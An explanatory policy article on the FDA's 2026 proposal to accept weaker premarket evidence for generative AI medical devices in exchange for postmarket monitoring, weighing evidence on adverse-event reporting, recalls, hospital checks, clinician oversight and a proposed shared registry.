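When no built-in limit can contain a product's mistakes, somebody has to notice them after patients have started using it. In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices, the FDA raised the possibility of accepting "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring once the device is on sale. A maker would need less evidence to get approval but would have to gather more afterwards. Innolitics thinks this proposal could be the most important part of the paper.

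According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the maker could monitor a product by periodically repeating its benchmark tests, having clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and checking for drift. The FDA also asks whether "supervisory" software agents could do some of this work.

### Less evidence now, more later

Innolitics argues that a study before approval captures one version of a product, tested on one group of patients, months before launch. Monitoring covers later versions, and patients whom nobody thought to include. Radman, of the US National Institutes of Health, made a related point at the FDA's advisory committee meeting in 2024. According to Craven (2024), in *Generative AI*, he said that people often don't realize which safeguards they need until something has happened. Money matters too. A company has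 to pay for premarket studies before it has any sales, and Innolitics says the cost can bankrupt it. (The firm would probably gain if more AI devices reached the market.)

The main objection to replacing testing with monitoring is that faults would be discovered through harm to patients. Suppose a product seriously harms one patient in 2,000, and its maker starts an investigation after five reports. If hospitals recognize and report half of the cases, about ten patients are harmed before the investigation starts. If they recognize and report one case in 50, about 250 are. Selling the product to more hospitals brings the fifth report sooner, but it doesn't reduce the number of patients harmed first.

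Withdrawing a product also takes time. At 5,000 uses a day, this product harms two or three patients daily, so if the maker takes 60 days to investigate and withdraw it, about 150 more patients will be harmed. The maker of a cloud product can switch it off in minutes, but only after somebody has decided that the reports are real and the product is to blame. A hospital that has cut staff because of the product may also be reluctant to give it up.

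A shadow deployment of 6,000 cases would have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one of these errors before the product could hurt anybody. But experts would have to check 6,000 answers, and patients who would benefit from the product would have to wait for it. Whether the extra work and delay are worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how much of the harm somebody would notice in live use.

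Companies in the FDA's TEMPO pilot collect data from real use while exempt from the premarket authorization requirements, MedTech Dive reported. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent. This product is hard to monitor because a patient who gets worse after bad advice may look much like one who would have got worse anyway.

### Does the FDA have the power?

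The discussion paper leaves this question open. Lenz thinks the ideas for testing before approval fit within existing processes, but the ideas for monitoring afterwards may not.

Under section 522 of the federal law on drugs and devices, the FDA can already order a maker to collect data on a device that is on sale. But Coleman and Pencina (2025) report in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a proposal from the US think tank Paragon Health Institute, that the agency describes this authority as limited and says it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance much. The FDA can also require monitoring when it first authorizes a new type of device. Craven describes how it did this in April 2024 for software that predicts sepsis. Makers of that type of software must now have, and carry out, a plan for managing its performance after launch.

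It is less clear that the FDA would accept weaker evidence in return. Lenz points out that earlier FDA guidance already let the agency authorize a device with unresolved questions about its effectiveness, if later data could answer them. In her experience, the agency has been reluctant to do so. She adds that if it changes its practice for generative AI, it might do the same for other devices.

### What monitoring finds now

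The FDA's main source of information about devices in use is MAUDE, a public database of reported problems. Makers have to report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either, and doctors can report voluntarily. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined reports on 823 AI devices authorized from 2010 to 2023. It found 943 reports, nearly all about a handful of products, so most of the devices had none.

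That could mean that most of the devices are safe or that nobody recognizes their errors, and MAUDE can't distinguish between the two. IDx-DR missed about one in eight people with retinopathy in its trial, a rate that the FDA accepted. A clinic has little reason to report a missed case as a malfunction, and probably won't learn of it until the patient's next eye exam. If the software began to miss one in four, the database might look the same. MAUDE also doesn't record how often hospitals use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. Babic and colleagues conclude that the system is inadequate for assessing AI devices, partly because it has no good way to capture drift.

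*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorization. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause.

These recalls were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation, so an ordinary clinical study might have caught some of the faults first. Supporters of trading premarket testing for monitoring could cite the recalls as evidence that use reveals faults that premarket review misses, but that evidence is weaker if a study would have caught the same faults. The link between missing validation and recalls may not be causal, because the devices may have differed in other ways. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted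 for more than 90% of the recalls. Their products may be worse, or they may have more customers to notice a fault.

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey. About 65% used predictive models, many of which are not regulated devices. Of those hospitals, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. A federal brief on the 2024 survey reported higher shares, roughly four in five for accuracy and three in four for bias.

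These figures are encouraging, but they are self-reported and show little about how good the hospitals' checks were. A hospital that compared the AUROC once, before installing the model, could count as having checked its accuracy. That check would have missed all four of the declining systems that Kopanitsa followed, since they had all passed their tests before deployment.

On this evidence, monitoring can't yet replace much testing. The reporting system detects failures that look like broken equipment, but the errors most typical of AI look like ordinary illness or medical mistakes. The FDA would have to require better monitoring, and see it working, before it relaxed the evidence needed for approval. If it relaxed the evidence first and nobody carried out the monitoring plan, a product would be sold on thin evidence with no monitoring to make up for it.

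### Who sees what

The FDA's paper would make manufacturers responsible for monitoring, with possible roles for clinicians, hospitals and insurers, according to MedTech Dive. Arnold & Porter notes that the agency also asks about professional societies and standards bodies.

A manufacturer can see how its product behaves at every hospital that uses it. If the share of X-rays marked "urgent" doubles at all 200 hospitals on the same day, the manufacturer can notice at once and suspect its latest update. But it seldom learns whether the patients were really ill, and so which alerts were right, because that information is in the hospitals' records.

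Hospitals, by contrast, eventually learn what happened to most of their patients, but they can't see inside the model, and a fault that affects one patient in 10,000 may not appear at a given hospital for years. The American Hospital Association (AHA), which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other healthcare organizations, told the FDA in a December 2025 letter that the "black box" nature of many systems makes flaws harder for its members to find. It added that some rural hospitals may not have the staff to monitor AI at all, as MedTech Dive reported. If a rule left monitoring to hospitals, patients at the smallest ones would therefore get the least protection.

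Regulators rely on information that others send them. The FDA can't examine hospital records for every AI device it has authorized. Former FDA Commissioner Califf has said that the agency can't oversee AI in use on its own, according to Coleman and Pencina.

Insurers could catch some errors that hospitals miss. If software misses a tumor at one hospital and a doctor at another finds it 18 months later, both hospitals may fail to connect the two events. The patient's insurer has a record of both visits because it paid for them. Claims data are crude and don't include the software's output, but an insurer that knew which scans the software had analyzed could check for unexpected cancers afterwards.

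The sensible division of monitoring gives each task to whoever has the information for it. The manufacturer would track versions and behavior across sites, hospitals would supply data on patient outcomes, and the FDA would set the thresholds and act when a product crosses them. Somebody still has to pay hospitals for the outcome data, because extracting it takes work and mostly benefits other hospitals' patients.

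### What a clinician can catch

Doctors already act as a safeguard, since a radiologist who sees a collapsed lung on an X-ray that the software labeled normal can overrule the software. This works when the clinician can check the answer independently and has time to do so.

A wrong probability is much harder to catch. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of a complication for each of 20 patients, but the true risk has risen to 30%. Their doctor should expect six complications instead of four. But six or more would occur about one time in five even if the true risk were still 20%, so a doctor who kept careful count would have little reason to suspect the model.

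Clinicians are also badly placed to notice what the software leaves out. A nurse who responds to a false alarm finds a patient who seems well, but has no particular reason to look when the software misses a problem. Rare errors are hard to catch too. If the software makes one serious mistake in 200 cases and a doctor sees ten cases a day, the doctor will meet one about every four weeks, after nearly 200 answers that gave no reason for doubt. Checking every answer thoroughly enough to catch that mistake would use up the time the software was meant to save.

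The FDA recognizes some of these limits. It is considering whether products for patients carry more risk than products for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge an answer. It is asking a similar question about products for generalists, according to Arnold & Porter. Crowell & Moring add that the agency may treat measurements and laboratory results as riskier because users often can't verify how the software arrived at them. Having a clinician sign off on such a result therefore adds little protection.

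Sampled review avoids some of the problems because the reviewers are looking for mistakes and can include cases in which the software flagged nothing. But the samples need to be large. If a product makes one serious error in every 1,000 outputs, clinicians who review 100 outputs a month have about a 10% chance of seeing one in a given month. They would need to review about 3,000 to have a 95% chance.

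### A shared registry and repeated tests

Coleman and Pencina propose getting more from the same effort by concentrating on certain products and sharing the results. They would leave most devices to the existing safety rules. Extra surveillance would apply to devices that pose a moderate or high risk to patients and are "unpredictable", meaning that they can give different outputs for identical inputs.

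Some of those devices would face periodic revalidation. The hospital would rerun the maker's original test cases and confirm that the results were still acceptable, and the time between tests would lengthen if the device stayed stable. This takes little work because the cases already have correct answers. It also lets the hospital keep its patient records private from the maker, and the maker keep its code private from the hospital.

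Old test cases are good for detecting a change in the product, such as a new version of a supplier's model, but they can't reveal a change in the patients. At Clalit, the old cases would have contained the old LDH values, and the model would have passed every time. The proposal does allow extra tests on a hospital's own data. Lengthening the intervals is also risky for a product that somebody else can change. With gaps of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, the tests fall in months 3, 9, 21 and 45. If a supplier replaced its model in month 22, hospitals would use an untested version for nearly two years. Retesting after every known change, and at random times in between, would be safer.

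Other devices, whose variation comes from the model itself, would get performance monitoring. Hospitals would use their electronic records to collect wrong outputs, signs of declining performance and safety events, including malfunctions that hurt nobody. All the results would go into a shared registry, which hospitals using the same device could join voluntarily. Software would turn each hospital's records into anonymous summaries, and the registry would alert the hospitals, the maker and, where appropriate, the FDA.

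The registry is the strongest part of the plan. Suppose a device makes a serious error once in 10,000 uses and each hospital uses it 2,000 times a year. One hospital would see such an error about once every five years, while 100 hospitals would see about 20 a year between them. Comparing hospitals can also help locate the source of a fault. If performance falls at only one hospital, the likely cause is its own equipment or habits, but if it falls everywhere at once, the likely cause is the product. Jackson, a psychologist on the FDA's advisory committee, had asked for monitoring that could distinguish product failure from implementation failure, and the committee had discussed a central database that would sort errors by severity.

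Pooling doesn't help, though, if hospitals never compare predictions with outcomes, because they can't pool errors that nobody has recognized. The definition of "unpredictable" also appears to exclude ordinary locked models, such as the systems in Kopanitsa's study, which would have declined without entering the registry.

Coleman and Pencina expect makers to join voluntarily because they fear lawsuits. A device maker can sometimes defend itself by arguing that it warned the doctor, who then chose to use the product. Coleman and Pencina argue that this defense would not work for a complex AI system whose risks a doctor can't fully assess. But liability can discourage monitoring, because a maker that records its product's errors creates evidence for people who sue it. A legal rule protecting makers who report problems early might help.

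They also suggest that an electronic health record supplier could run the registry. Such a supplier has the data, but it could end up monitoring its own products, since 79% of the model-using hospitals that Nong and colleagues studied had models from their records supplier. An independent body should therefore at least be able to audit the results.

The plan is still a proposal. Its next steps include finding hospitals and makers for a pilot, agreeing on data standards and working out who pays.

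### What people told the FDA

RAPS counted more than 500 comments on the August paper. They came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Provider groups want developers held responsible, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA's requirements to rise gradually with risk and account for a product's postmarket controls. The Chamber also asks for examples of when a shadow deployment would give reliable enough evidence to support an application, which could let some companies avoid a larger study.

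The same groups had set out their views on monitoring in more detail a year earlier, when the FDA asked how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. That request drew more than 100 comments:

| Group | Who should monitor | What the group wanted |
|---|---|---|
| AdvaMed (device makers) | Makers, under existing quality rules | An approach scaled to risk, with no duplicate requirements |
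| Medical Device Manufacturers Association | Makers | Special monitoring only in special cases, and perhaps none for locked models |
| American Hospital Association | Makers | Anything from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance, depending on risk |
| American College of Surgeons | Makers, not surgeons | Postmarket monitoring |
| Patient advocates | No single answer | Public results, notice of model updates, and measures that reflect patients' experience |

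The manufacturers' association has a point that monitoring should be proportionate, because software that updates itself needs more of it than software that doesn't. But exempting locked models would be a mistake, because their performance can decline even when no one changes them.

The hospitals' position lends some support to the FDA's later idea. The AHA suggested that letting makers submit detailed monitoring plans could streamline clearance, the trade magazine 24x7 reported. It also asked the FDA to update its adverse-event reports to cover unstable algorithms and differences between training data and real patients. A better report form would help, but hospitals would still have to recognize errors before they could report them.

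Patients raised harms that neither side's proposals would measure well. Downing, who leads the patient group Light Collective, listed extra visits and tests, confusion about why a treatment plan changed, and distress when software contradicts what people know about their own bodies. A false alarm that leads to two needless scans would probably never be reported to MAUDE, although such false alarms may be the most common way diagnostic products harm patients.

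The FDA does not appear to have responded formally to the comments by early December 2026. The health department's spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September that the agency would use the discussion to develop guidance. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. The agency published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, it made policy one product at a time, approving its first change control plans in 2020. It could do the same here by authorizing a single product on less evidence than usual, with monitoring as a condition.
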